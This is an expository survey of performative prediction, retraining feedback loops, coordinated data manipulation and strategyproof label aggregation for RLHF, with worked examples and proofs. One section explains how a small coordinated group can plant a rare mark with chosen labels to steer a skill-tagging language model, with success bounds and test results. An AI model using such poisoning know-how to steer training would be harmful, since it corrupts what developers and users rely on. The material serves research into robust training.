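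Calibration does not guarantee a low error either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Forecasts that alternate at random between 50% and slightly more are stable and almost perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time. But they explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible squared error, about 0.25. Always forecasting 0 would have reduced the chance of the event to 1% and the error to 0.01. Perdomo proves that a learner can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently when forecasts affect only outcomes, however abruptly the outcomes respond.

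Learners often settle for stability because they can check it. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a learner can test a model for stability using only the data the model produced. To confirm that a model is optimal, the learner would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

### What survives retraining

The convergence theorem assumes that all the data respond to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share $w$ of the data come from a source that the model does not affect. Retraining then converges if the sensitivity of the remaining data is below $\gamma/((1-w)\beta)$, which is twice the original limit when half the data are unaffected. If the outside source drifts, the stable point moves with it. They show that the total extra loss from lagging behind the stable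 point grows at most in proportion to the distance it travels.

Even a small unaffected component can matter a great deal. A video platform promotes the videos that it expects people to watch, so its predictions largely produce its viewing figures. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the average outcome for item $x$ is $s(x)+b f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the deployed prediction and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The *stable signal* $s(x)$ is the part that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality. If the learner minimises squared error plus a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, each round gives

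$$f_{t+1}(x)=\frac{s(x)+b f_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges to $s(x)/(1+\delta-b)$ whenever $|b| < 1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. The predictions may be too large or too small, but they rank the videos by $s$. Hardt shows that a platform that needs only the ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round.

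The ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a stable signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.5, while a better video has a signal of 1.2 and a strength of 0.2. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 2 and 1.5, so the worse video ranks first. Any penalty above 1 restores the correct order, but the platform can know this only if it knows how the two strengths differ.

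Interested parties cause a deeper problem, because retraining can settle on a prediction that is stable but wrong. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10 and raters can see the model's predicted score. They report the midpoint between that score and their honest opinion of 5, then add 1 because they gain when answers score well. If the model starts at 5, the raters report 6. Retraining then moves the prediction to 6, 6.5 and 6.75, and it eventually settles at 7. At that point the prediction matches the reports and retraining changes nothing, but the score is 2 points too high, twice the 1 point that the raters added.

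Hardt shows that a learner can recover the feedback strength from two rounds of retraining if nothing else changes. The prediction rose by 1 and then by 0.5, so the strength is 0.5. The learner can also calculate that 3.5 points of each report do not depend on the model. It cannot separate the 2.5 points that come from the raters' honest opinion from the 1 point that comes from their self-interest, so a stable loop is not evidence that the reports are honest.

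### Loops that train language models

Developers increasingly train language models on text that includes the output of earlier models. Hardt treats the share of real text as the stable signal. If each model fits its training data perfectly and 90% of that data comes from the previous model, the gap between the model and real text shrinks by 10% a round, to about a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old text and add more in the same proportions, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. With no real text, the model keeps its initial errors. These calculations assume unlimited data, so they leave out the sampling errors that accumulate in practice.

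In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users also choose which outputs go back into training, and their tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without real data, the training loop has an equilibrium for every possible output, where the model produces only that output and users like it best. An output with a large enough early advantage takes over. With enough real data, the loop has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

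Wei and colleagues tested this on an image generator with simulated users. When the users initially favoured aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially favoured cats, the share of cats rose instead. When 90% of the training images were real, all ten classes kept close to equal shares whichever class the users favoured. The users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so their initial tastes probably caused most of the shift.

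The result with real images is also far outside the range the theorem covers. Even if users chose almost at random, the theorem would require about five sixths of the data to be real. For users as selective as those in the experiment, it would allow less than one part in ten billion of the data to be synthetic, whereas Wei and colleagues used 10%. They note that the constants in the theorem describe the worst case.

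A similar loop arises when developers repeat RLHF, refitting the reward model to comparisons of the chatbot's new answers. They hope to correct errors that the chatbot has learned to exploit. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that the loop can reinforce those errors instead. In their small-scale simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what raters value. Standard training ignores how the chatbot's current answers will change the reward model. They propose adjusting each answer's reward by an estimate of how refitting on that answer would change the answer's score, which lowers the reward for overrated answers.

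They tested the remedy on a chatbot with about a billion parameters, using a second language model in place of human raters. On 817 questions, a judge model preferred the adjusted chatbot to the standard one in 63% of comparisons, excluding ties. That version computed the adjustment from the second model's true preferences, which developers cannot do with people. A version that estimated the adjustment from successive reward models won 55%. Both versions also rely on honest labels. If raters inflate the scores of flattering answers, the adjustment raises the reward for those answers until the reward model has learned the inflated scores.

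Several assumptions behind the general theorems remain untested for large models, or are known to fail. Gauthier and colleagues point out that strong convexity does not hold globally for large neural reward models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic framework, a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. Chatbot users, however, carry habits and expectations from one version to the next. These experiments also did not measure how sensitive real raters are to a model. Perdomo and colleagues simulated borrowers' responses, Wei and colleagues simulated tastes, and Gauthier and colleagues used a stand-in rater with fixed preferences that the chatbot could not influence.

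### Suppliers who coordinate

One supplier among millions can hardly change what a model learns, but a coordinated group can. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of all suppliers. Each member adds a rare mark to their own data, such as unusual formatting in a résumé, and attaches the label that the group wants the classifier to learn. The group's success $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the trained classifier gives that label to a random person who adds the mark. For the best possible classifier on the combined data,

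$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and $\Delta$ (at most 1) is how much less likely the group's label is than the most likely label on such data. The group only needs to outnumber the ordinary records with the same mark, so a small group can succeed if the mark is rare. If one résumé in a thousand already has the formatting and $\Delta$ is 1, a group of 1% succeeds at least 90% of the time.

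The formula gives the group's minimum guaranteed influence but no upper limit, so a learner cannot use it to show that a small group is harmless.

Some groups control their features but not their labels. In that case, members who already have the desired label can add the mark while the rest do nothing. If every kind of record has at least a 10% chance of carrying that label, the group needs about 9% of all suppliers for the same guarantee. Coordination is therefore harder, but still possible, when the learner assigns the labels itself.

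Hardt and colleagues tested both strategies on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a language model that tags each résumé with skills. The group succeeded almost every time with fewer than a hundred altered résumés when it controlled the labels, but needed a few hundred when it did not. Better-trained models were easier to influence. Replacing some of the other labels with random ones also helped the group, because it weakened the patterns that competed with the mark. Careless labeling by others may therefore make a coordinated group more powerful.

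Groups lose influence when they coordinate badly. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, find that a group twice as large as another can do worse if its members make four times as many mistakes carrying out the plan. Groups can also unintentionally interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, a second group cut the first one's effect by as much as 75%. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derive bounds that each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others, and confirm them on synthetic and US Census data.

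Coordination can also make retraining appear to work better. Lee and Zrnic note that a group that keeps submitting the same data acts as the unaffected source in their analysis, and that earlier work found faster convergence when such a group was present. The learner's model then settles sooner, but the group has helped determine where it settles.

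## Learning rules that make honest labels the best choice

A learner that retrains on inflated ratings cannot separate the inflation from the raters' honest opinions, but it can choose a rule under which raters gain nothing by inflating their ratings. For simple estimates, such rules exist and reduce accuracy only slightly, even without payments. The loss of accuracy grows as the learner estimates more quantities at once, and for a chatbot trained on many people's preferences it can be too large to accept unless the learner makes strong assumptions.

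### One number from several reports

Five labelers rate an answer, and their honest ratings are 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Like the two labelers in the first section, each wants the final rating to be close to their own opinion. Exaggerating can help them if the final rating is the mean, but not if it is the median. The labeler whose opinion is 8 can raise the mean from 6 to 6.4 by reporting 10, but can't raise the median above 5 with any report.

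The median is also *group strategyproof*, which means that no coalition can misreport so that one member gains and no member loses. For example, to push the median above 5, at least one of the labelers at 3, 4 or 5 has to report a number above 5, and that labeler ends up worse off.

As Chen and colleagues recount, Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule that treats labelers alike is a variation on the median. The learner adds $n+1$ fixed numbers, which can include plus or minus infinity, to the $n$ reports and takes the median of them all. Taking the lower of two ratings, as in the first section, is the same as adding minus infinity twice and plus infinity once. The added numbers work like a prior estimate that no labeler can influence. For example, a learner that expects a rating of about 6 could add 6 twice and split the other four numbers evenly between plus and minus infinity. The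 five opinions above would then give 6 instead of 5.

The median loses some accuracy compared with the mean. If half the labelers say 0 and half say 10, the mean of 5 has an average squared error of 25, while the median returns 0 or 10 and has an average squared error of 50. This is the worst case when estimating a single number, because the median's average squared error is never more than twice the minimum.

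### Fitting a line to reported values

Suppose a fashion chain predicts each store's demand from its size by fitting a straight line to the managers' reports. The chain knows the sizes but not the true demands, and each manager wants the prediction for their own store to be right. *Least squares*, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. If three stores have sizes of −1, 0 and 1, measured from the average, and true demands of 0, 3 and 0, honest reports lead least squares to predict 1 for every store. The middle manager can raise their own store's prediction to its true demand of 3 by reporting 9, which also raises the predictions for the other two stores to 3.

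When a party raises its report by 1, its own prediction rises by its *leverage*, a number between 0 and 1 that the learner can compute from the features alone. The middle store has a leverage of 1/3, so exaggerating by 6 raised its prediction by 2. The leverages add up to $d$, the number of coefficients in the formula (here 2, a slope and an intercept), so most parties in a large dataset have little leverage, but they can make up for it with larger lies.

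*Least absolute deviations* minimises the sum of absolute errors instead. For the three stores it predicts 0 everywhere, whatever the middle manager reports. In general, a manager can't gain by misreporting. Suppose their true demand lies above the fitted line. If they report a different number that is also above the line, any small shift of the line changes the sum of errors by the same amount as before. The sum is convex, so a line that no small shift improves is the best overall, and the same line therefore remains the best. If they report a number below the line, the prediction for their store can only stay the same or fall, which doesn't help them.

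Several lines sometimes tie for the smallest sum, so the learner must choose a suitable tie-breaking rule in advance. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia proved that, with such a rule, the method is group strategyproof for any convex family of prediction functions, including curves. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to weighted sums, as long as the weights do not depend on the reports, and to convex penalties like those used to prevent overfitting. They also found that fitting a line to the 40th percentile is not strategyproof, even though taking the 40th percentile of single numbers is.

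### The price of honesty in regression

Least absolute deviations can fit very badly. Suppose the chain predicts demand as $\beta$ times size. One large store has a size of 10 and a demand of 10, and eleven small stores each have a size of 1 and no demand. The sum of absolute errors is $10|1-\beta|+11|\beta|$, which is lowest at $\beta=0$. The chain therefore predicts no demand for the large store, and the total squared error is 100. Least squares would give a $\beta$ of about 0.9 and a total squared error of about 9.9.

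Until recently, the best known guarantee for a deterministic strategyproof rule allowed a squared error of up to $n$ times the minimum for $n$ parties. Chen and colleagues had shown only that no such rule can guarantee a factor below 2. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, closed this gap by weighting each absolute error by the square root of the party's leverage $h_i$:

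$$\min_\beta \sum_i \sqrt{h_i}\;\big|y_i - x_i^\top\beta\big|.$$

Here $x_i$ contains the party's features and $y_i$ is its report. The large store has a leverage of 100/111 and each small store has 1/111, so the sum is now proportional to $100|1-\beta|+11|\beta|$. The minimum moves to $\beta=1$, where the squared error is 11, which is 11% above the least possible. The weights depend only on public features, so the rule remains group strategyproof.

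Huang and colleagues prove that the squared error of this rule is at most $d+1$ times the minimum. They split the error into two perpendicular parts. The first is the least-squares error, which no choice of coefficients can remove, and its squared length is the minimum. The second is the difference between the rule's predictions and those of least squares, and its length is at most the weighted sum of the rule's absolute errors. The rule minimises that sum, so the sum is no larger than the same sum for the least-squares fit. Because the leverages add up to $d$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the least-squares sum by $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the least-squares error. The squared length of the second part is therefore at most $d$ times the minimum, which gives $d+1$ in total.

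The factor is tight, because for every $d$ there are features for which no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller one. The factor is 2 with one coefficient, as for the median, and 21 with twenty, however many parties report. Least squares has the smallest error on the labels it receives, but Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory test that found more misreporting under it, so its error on the true labels can be larger.

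Choosing the output partly at random can reduce the extra error that comes from keeping labelers honest. Two labelers hold opinions of 8 and 6. The learner returns the mean half the time, and otherwise returns one of the two reports at random. If the first labeler exaggerates by a small amount $\delta$, the mean moves $\delta/2$ closer to 8. The learner uses the mean only half the time, so the labeler gains $\delta/4$ on average. But a quarter of the time the learner returns that labeler's own report, which is now wrong by $\delta$, so the expected loss is also $\delta/4$ and the labeler gains nothing by lying. The expected squared error is 1.5 times the minimum, compared with 2 times for the median.

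For more coefficients, Huang and colleagues draw about $d/2$ parties at random, favouring groups with diverse features. They fit those parties' reports exactly and use the remaining freedom to minimise everyone's squared error. The factor becomes

$$2-\frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil+1},$$

where $\lceil d/2\rceil$ is $d/2$ rounded up. With twenty coefficients it is 1.91 instead of 21.

This works only if parties mind an error in proportion to its size. Suppose the first labeler instead minds it in proportion to its square. A slightly false report of their own then does them almost no harm, while the mean is still a full point away from their opinion, so their best response is to report 8.67. Huang and colleagues prove that no lottery can guarantee less than $d+1$ for such parties, although for any other power of the error some lottery can. A learner seldom knows how its labelers feel about large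 errors, but the deterministic rule doesn't require that knowledge, since it works for anyone who prefers a prediction closer to their true value.

### When labelers care about the whole model

Each manager cared about a single prediction, but a labeler who helps train a chatbot may care about everything it says. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$ and each labeler by a list of weights $\theta$. An answer's value to a labeler is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the labeler's weight for that feature. The two labelers from the first section have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The balanced answer $a$ has features (½, ½) and the leaning answer $b$ has (¾, 0).

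| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first labeler | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to the second labeler | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Value to the first labeler if he reports (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average the learner then computes | 1/4 | 3/8 |

In the example from the first section, the first labeler lies by reporting (1, −1), which raises his payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers average welfare from 1/2 to 3/8.

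A learner that maximises the value to the worst-off labeler can also be manipulated by a false report. If the second labeler instead has weights of (½, ½), answer $a$ is worth 1/2 to both labelers, while $b$ is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second, so this learner picks $a$. If the first labeler again reports (1, −1), $a$ appears to be worth nothing to him, so the learner switches to $b$. The worst-off labeler now gets 3/8 instead of 1/2.

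A labeler can also pretend to care about something irrelevant. In the case from the first section where one labeler destroys nearly all welfare, the answer he slightly prefers has a feature that nobody values. He claims to value that feature as highly as the scale allows, and this claim outweighs everyone else's real preferences.

### The limit from voting theory

These failures do not come from a poor choice of formula. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof deterministic voting rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

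Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning a training method into a voting rule. They take one prompt with several possible answers and give each answer its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method for $k$ such labelers would also be a strategyproof way of voting on the answers, so the theorem leaves two possibilities.

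A strategyproof method may always follow the same labeler. If that labeler's favourite answer is worth almost nothing to the others, and they all favour that labeler's second choice, the method achieves a total value of about 1 when nearly $k$ was possible. Alternatively, the method may only ever choose between two fixed answers, and if everybody wants other answers, it achieves almost nothing. No strategyproof method can therefore guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, which is half with two labelers and 1% with a hundred. More data does not help, because this limit holds even when the learner knows every reported preference exactly.

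Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help either. Suppose each of a hundred labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. A random dictator yields an average value of about 0.01, while the second choice would yield 0.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a later theorem of Gibbard's to extend the limit to all lotteries. That theorem requires honesty to be the best choice however strong the preferences behind a ranking are, but their construction ensures this only for the particular values they chose. The limit is therefore better supported for rules that do not randomise.

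### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and settle for approximate honesty. Their rule is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most likely. The rule has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons.
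2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler used. The region shrinks as the labeler makes more comparisons.
3. Pick one point from each labeler's region and take the median of each weight separately. Repeating this for every combination of points gives a set $\mathscr{C}$ of possible medians.
4. For each policy $\pi$, find the lowest average value that any median in $\mathscr{C}$ gives it, and choose the policy for which this value is highest:

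$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta\in\mathscr{C}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\theta,\phi(s,\pi(s))\rangle\big].$$

Here $s$ is a prompt and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's answer. The pessimism in the last step stops the learner from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data contain little information about it.

The guarantee depends on the *hyperrectangle assumption* that the average features the policies can achieve fill a box. If the features are detail and caution, for example, the chatbot must be able to set each one anywhere in its range regardless of the other. For any set of weights, the best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median weight matters, so the labelers in effect take a majority vote on each feature. A labeler who wants more detail does best to report a positive weight, and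 exaggerating that weight changes nothing. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because each vote has only two options and a labeler's values for the features add up.

Answers $a$ and $b$ do not form a box, because a chatbot that mixes them can gain more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second. A labeler can then manipulate the median. Suppose three labelers have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (0.6, 0). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, which give $a$ a score of 0.5 and $b$ a score of 0.45, so the learner chooses $a$. The first labeler values $b$ at 0.75 and $a$ at 0.7. By reporting (1, 0), he lowers the second median to 0 and the score of $a$ to 0.3, and the learner switches to $b$. Real features often conflict in this way, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

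Under the assumption, honesty is exactly optimal when the learner knows the reported weights. In practice it has to estimate them from $n$ comparisons per labeler, and an estimation error can flip the sign of a median that lies near zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound what labeler $i$ can gain by lying and how much welfare the rule loses if everyone is honest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

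$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of welfare}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is now the number of features. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small if the labeler's comparisons provide information about every possible policy. That is a demanding requirement, but a lie could steer the learner towards any of them. The factor $\kappa^*$ concerns only the best policy.

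Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain from lying. Welfare loss is harder to reduce because it has two terms, and adding labelers shrinks the first but increases the second. To halve both, the learner needs four times as many labelers, each making 64 times as many comparisons.

The first term also relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their mean as the number of labelers grows, which happens if tastes are symmetric but not if they are lopsided. Suppose a third of labelers give detail a weight of 3 and the rest give it −1. The mean is 1/3, so the best policy provides as much detail as possible. The median is −1, so the rule chooses a policy that provides as little as possible, however many labelers take part. To be strategyproof, the rule has to ignore how strongly the minority feels, since the minority could otherwise exaggerate.

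### Where the guarantee stops

Real chatbots may violate other assumptions besides the box. The theory assumes that the features are known and that values are linear in them, but developers usually train a reward model's features along with its scores. A linear model can also misrepresent honest labels. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard fitting methods can score one answer above another even when every labeler prefers the second. This can happen because the reward model uses the same few weights for all comparisons, so ordering one pair wrongly can improve the overall fit even when the labelers agree on that pair.

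Each label must also be linked to the person who gave it, because the learner fits a separate set of weights to every labeler. Someone with three accounts gets three votes in every median. The theorems cover labelers who pretend to have different tastes and label consistently with them, but not labelers who pick out individual comparisons to falsify.

Most importantly, the guarantee covers one labeler at a time. Suppose three labelers vote on two features:

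| Labeler | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Value if all are honest | Value after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | −2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | −2 | −2 | 4 | −4 |

When all three labelers report honestly, the median weight on each feature is negative, so the policy sets both features to −1. If the first two labelers agree to report positive weights on both, the policy sets both features to 1. Each of them gains 2, the third loses 8, and average welfare falls from 2/3 to −2/3. Neither of the first two would gain by lying alone. Labelers can't all gain by colluding when the rule takes the median of a single number, but taking a separate median for each feature lets them trade votes.

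### The Borda count inside standard RLHF

In standard RLHF, an idealised reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell drew attention to this in RLHF, although Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in the score of any answer $y$ must leave the quality of the fit unchanged. This requires the average predicted win rate to equal the average actual one:

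$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn alternative. The right side is the Borda score of $y$. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

Voting for an unpopular answer over a strong rival can therefore change the winner. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, A, C. If the second group pretends to prefer C to A, the Borda scores change as follows.

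| Answer | Honest labels | Second group votes for C over A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although 60% of labelers still choose A over B. Some developers first replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. This lie then fails, because A still wins a majority against both B and C. But the Copeland rule isn't a dictatorship, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some other lie will work.

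Whoever supplies the answers for comparison can also change the winner, even if every label is honest. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. A has a Borda score of 70% and B has 67.5%. If a close copy of C is added, the scores become 73.3% for A and 76.7% for B, because B does better than A against both versions of C. Language models often produce such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer has to decide in advance when two answers count as close.

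### Weights that follow accuracy

When the learner can eventually check the answers, it can give more weight to labelers who prove accurate. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) consider a navigation service whose users judge which of two statements about traffic is right. Each user reports a probability, and the service trains its model on the weighted average of the reports. Road sensors later show which statement was right, and the service updates each user's weight.

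A careless update rewards exaggeration. Suppose the weight becomes 1 if the report was within 0.2 of the outcome (which is 0 or 1), 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A user who believes that congestion is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hao and Duan instead use

$$w_{t+1}=w_t\big(1-\alpha\,(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2\big),$$

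where $\alpha$ sets how severely the rule punishes errors. The same user now expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8, so honesty gives the higher expected weight.

Whether honesty is a user's best choice depends on the exact form of the rule. Hedge, a popular method in online learning, multiplies each user's weight by $e^{-\eta(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=1$, a user who believes the probability is 60% does best to report about 68%. Another common approach estimates the truth from the reports themselves and gives more weight to people who agree with that estimate, which rewards copying the majority. Taking the median of the reports avoids these incentives but never gives the most accurate user full control.

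Hao and Duan prove that, over $T$ rounds with $N$ users, their rule's total squared error exceeds that of the best single user by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. The bound on the average excess per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. If a round lasts a week, as they suggest it could, the bound with 50 users is 0.58 per round after a year. That is too weak to be useful, since always guessing 50% gives an error of only 0.25. The bound takes more than five years to fall below 0.25. In their experiments, learning was much faster than this worst case, and the probability of choosing the most accurate user rose from $1/N$ to over 0.9.

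The proof assumes that users want a high expected weight. Their influence actually depends on their share of the total weight, and maximising an expected share is a slightly different goal. The assumption is less accurate still if users care about the model's eventual outputs, as labelers do in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Such a user could build up weight by reporting honestly on routine questions and then lie on the few that matter to them. The method also cannot use labels that express a preference, because no later measurement can check them.

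### Voting on one question at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* avoids the box assumption in a different way. It treats a model's deployment as a list of questions with two answers each, and a labeler's welfare as the sum of their welfare on each question. The learner reduces each report to a vote on every question and combines the votes, for instance by majority. The learner can use any rule under which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. All such rules are strategyproof, because a labeler who exaggerates how much they prefer an answer still has only one vote for it.

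One of these rules answers each question as a randomly drawn labeler would. For the two labelers and answers $a$ and $b$, it gives each answer half the time. The average value is 7/16, between the 1/2 the learner gets from honest reports and the 3/8 it gets after the first labeler lies. A single model that gives both answers equally often has the same effect as keeping a separate model for each labeler.

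Pooled RLHF is closely related. If training and deployment use the same mix of questions, the trained model's effect on welfare is the same as if it drew a labeler at random and copied one of their choices. An honest labeler who slightly prefers $b$ would choose it slightly more than half the time, but does better by choosing it every time. Once everyone does this, the labels are plain votes and nobody can exaggerate any further. This explains how RLHF can be open to manipulation in the analysis of Kleine Buening and colleagues and yet approach a strategyproof vote in the limit. In that limit, the learner loses all information about how strongly people feel.

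The argument applies only to choices between two answers. When A and C are the only options, labelers who falsely vote for C over A get C more often, which they like less. When a chatbot selects one answer from many, C never appears, so the lie doesn't hurt them.

Rules that ignore the strength of preferences can greatly reduce welfare. If 99 labelers each gain 0.01 from an answer and the remaining labeler loses 2, a randomly drawn labeler will still choose it 99% of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that such rules can lose any fraction of the achievable welfare in the worst case. On four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the random-labeler rule lost only a limited fraction. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and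 differed in strength. The calculations treat the recorded choices as honest, so they measure how much welfare strategyproofness loses when nobody lies, not how much it would save when people do.

Both this rule and standard RLHF left some labelers worse off than a model that answers at random would. The same paper therefore also considers policies that maximise welfare while keeping each labeler's welfare above a minimum. These minimums depend on how much harm labelers report, and the paper does not show that such a policy is strategyproof, so a labeler who overstates a harm may pull the policy towards the one they prefer.

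Researchers also train neural networks to find rules that are approximately strategyproof, mostly for auctions. During training, the system searches for profitable lies and penalises the rule for each one it finds. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that this search often underestimates how much a party could gain by lying, so a rule that passes every check in training may still reward a lie that a more thorough search would find.

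## Scores and payments that reward honest reports

Without payments, a strategyproof way of training one chatbot for many people can lose almost all the value the chatbot could have given them. A learner with money can set payments so that each party profits most by reporting honestly. This is easiest when the truth becomes known later, as when a borrower repays or defaults.

### Paying for forecasts

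A forecaster states a probability $r$ that a borrower will repay, and the outcome $x$ is later 1 or 0. Suppose the learner pays $r$ if the borrower repays and $1-r$ otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 from saying so, but 0.7 from claiming certainty. The *quadratic score* pays $1-(r-x)^2$ instead. A forecaster with belief $p$ then expects

$$1-p(1-r)^2-(1-p)r^2 \;=\; 1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2.$$

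The report affects only the last term, which reaches its maximum of zero when $r=p$, so an honest report has the highest expected payment. The *logarithmic score* pays $\log r$ if the borrower repays and $\log(1-r)$ otherwise. Its expected value has the slope $p/r-(1-p)/(1-r)$, which is zero only at $r=p$. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster's expected payment is highest when they report the probability they believe. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed is the loss developers minimise when they train language models to predict text.

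Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes an event has probability $p$. For the quadratic score, $G(p) = 1-p(1-p)$, which rises from 0.75 at even odds to 1 at certainty. Under any proper score, a forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $r$ has an expected score equal to the height, at $p$, of the tangent to $G$ at $r$. Gneiting and Raftery proved that honesty is the only best report exactly when $G$ is strictly convex, because such a curve lies above all its tangents except where they touch it.

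### Adding a stake

Now suppose the forecaster is a broker who also gains $b$ for each unit of stated probability. The expected payoff becomes $1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2+br$, which is highest at

$$r=p+\frac{b}{2}.$$

With a belief of 0.7 and a stake of $b=0.2$, the broker reports 0.8. Even a tiny stake moves the report, because overstating by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the expected score by only $\delta^2$ and earns the broker $b\delta$. If the learner multiplies the score by $m$, the shift falls from $b/2$ to $b/(2m)$.

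Rewards for accuracy must therefore be large relative to the stake. To limit the shift to one percentage point, $m$ must be 50 times $b$. If a developer gains \$1 million by reporting a probability of 1 rather than 0 that its product is safe, the learner must make \$50 million depend on the forecast's accuracy.

Many stakes are lump sums paid when a report reaches a threshold. Suppose the bank approves loans at a stated probability of 0.8, and approval earns the broker a commission $B$. Reporting 0.8 instead of $p$ costs the broker $m(0.8-p)^2$, so brokers lie whenever their belief is less than $\sqrt{B/m}$ below the threshold. Even if the commission is only a hundredth of $m$, every broker whose belief is between 0.7 and 0.8 will report 0.8.

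The logarithmic score discourages false certainty better than the quadratic score does. With a belief of 0.98 and $b=0.2$, the broker reports 1 under the quadratic score but only 0.983 under the logarithmic score, which imposes an infinite penalty on a certain forecast that proves wrong. However, real forecasters cannot pay infinite penalties, and any cap on the loss weakens this protection.

A learner that knows $b$ can subtract $b/2$ from each report, as long as the reports stay below 1. This is seldom possible, because stakes are usually private and differ between parties. The learner can also try to remove the stake, for example by rewarding a model's confession only for its honesty.

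### Forecasts that change the outcome

A stake can also arise from the score itself. In the coin example from the section on performative prediction, the most accurate forecast was off by more than six points because it made the coin easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, so a forecast of $r$ leads to a run with probability

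$$f(r)=r-\tfrac32(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

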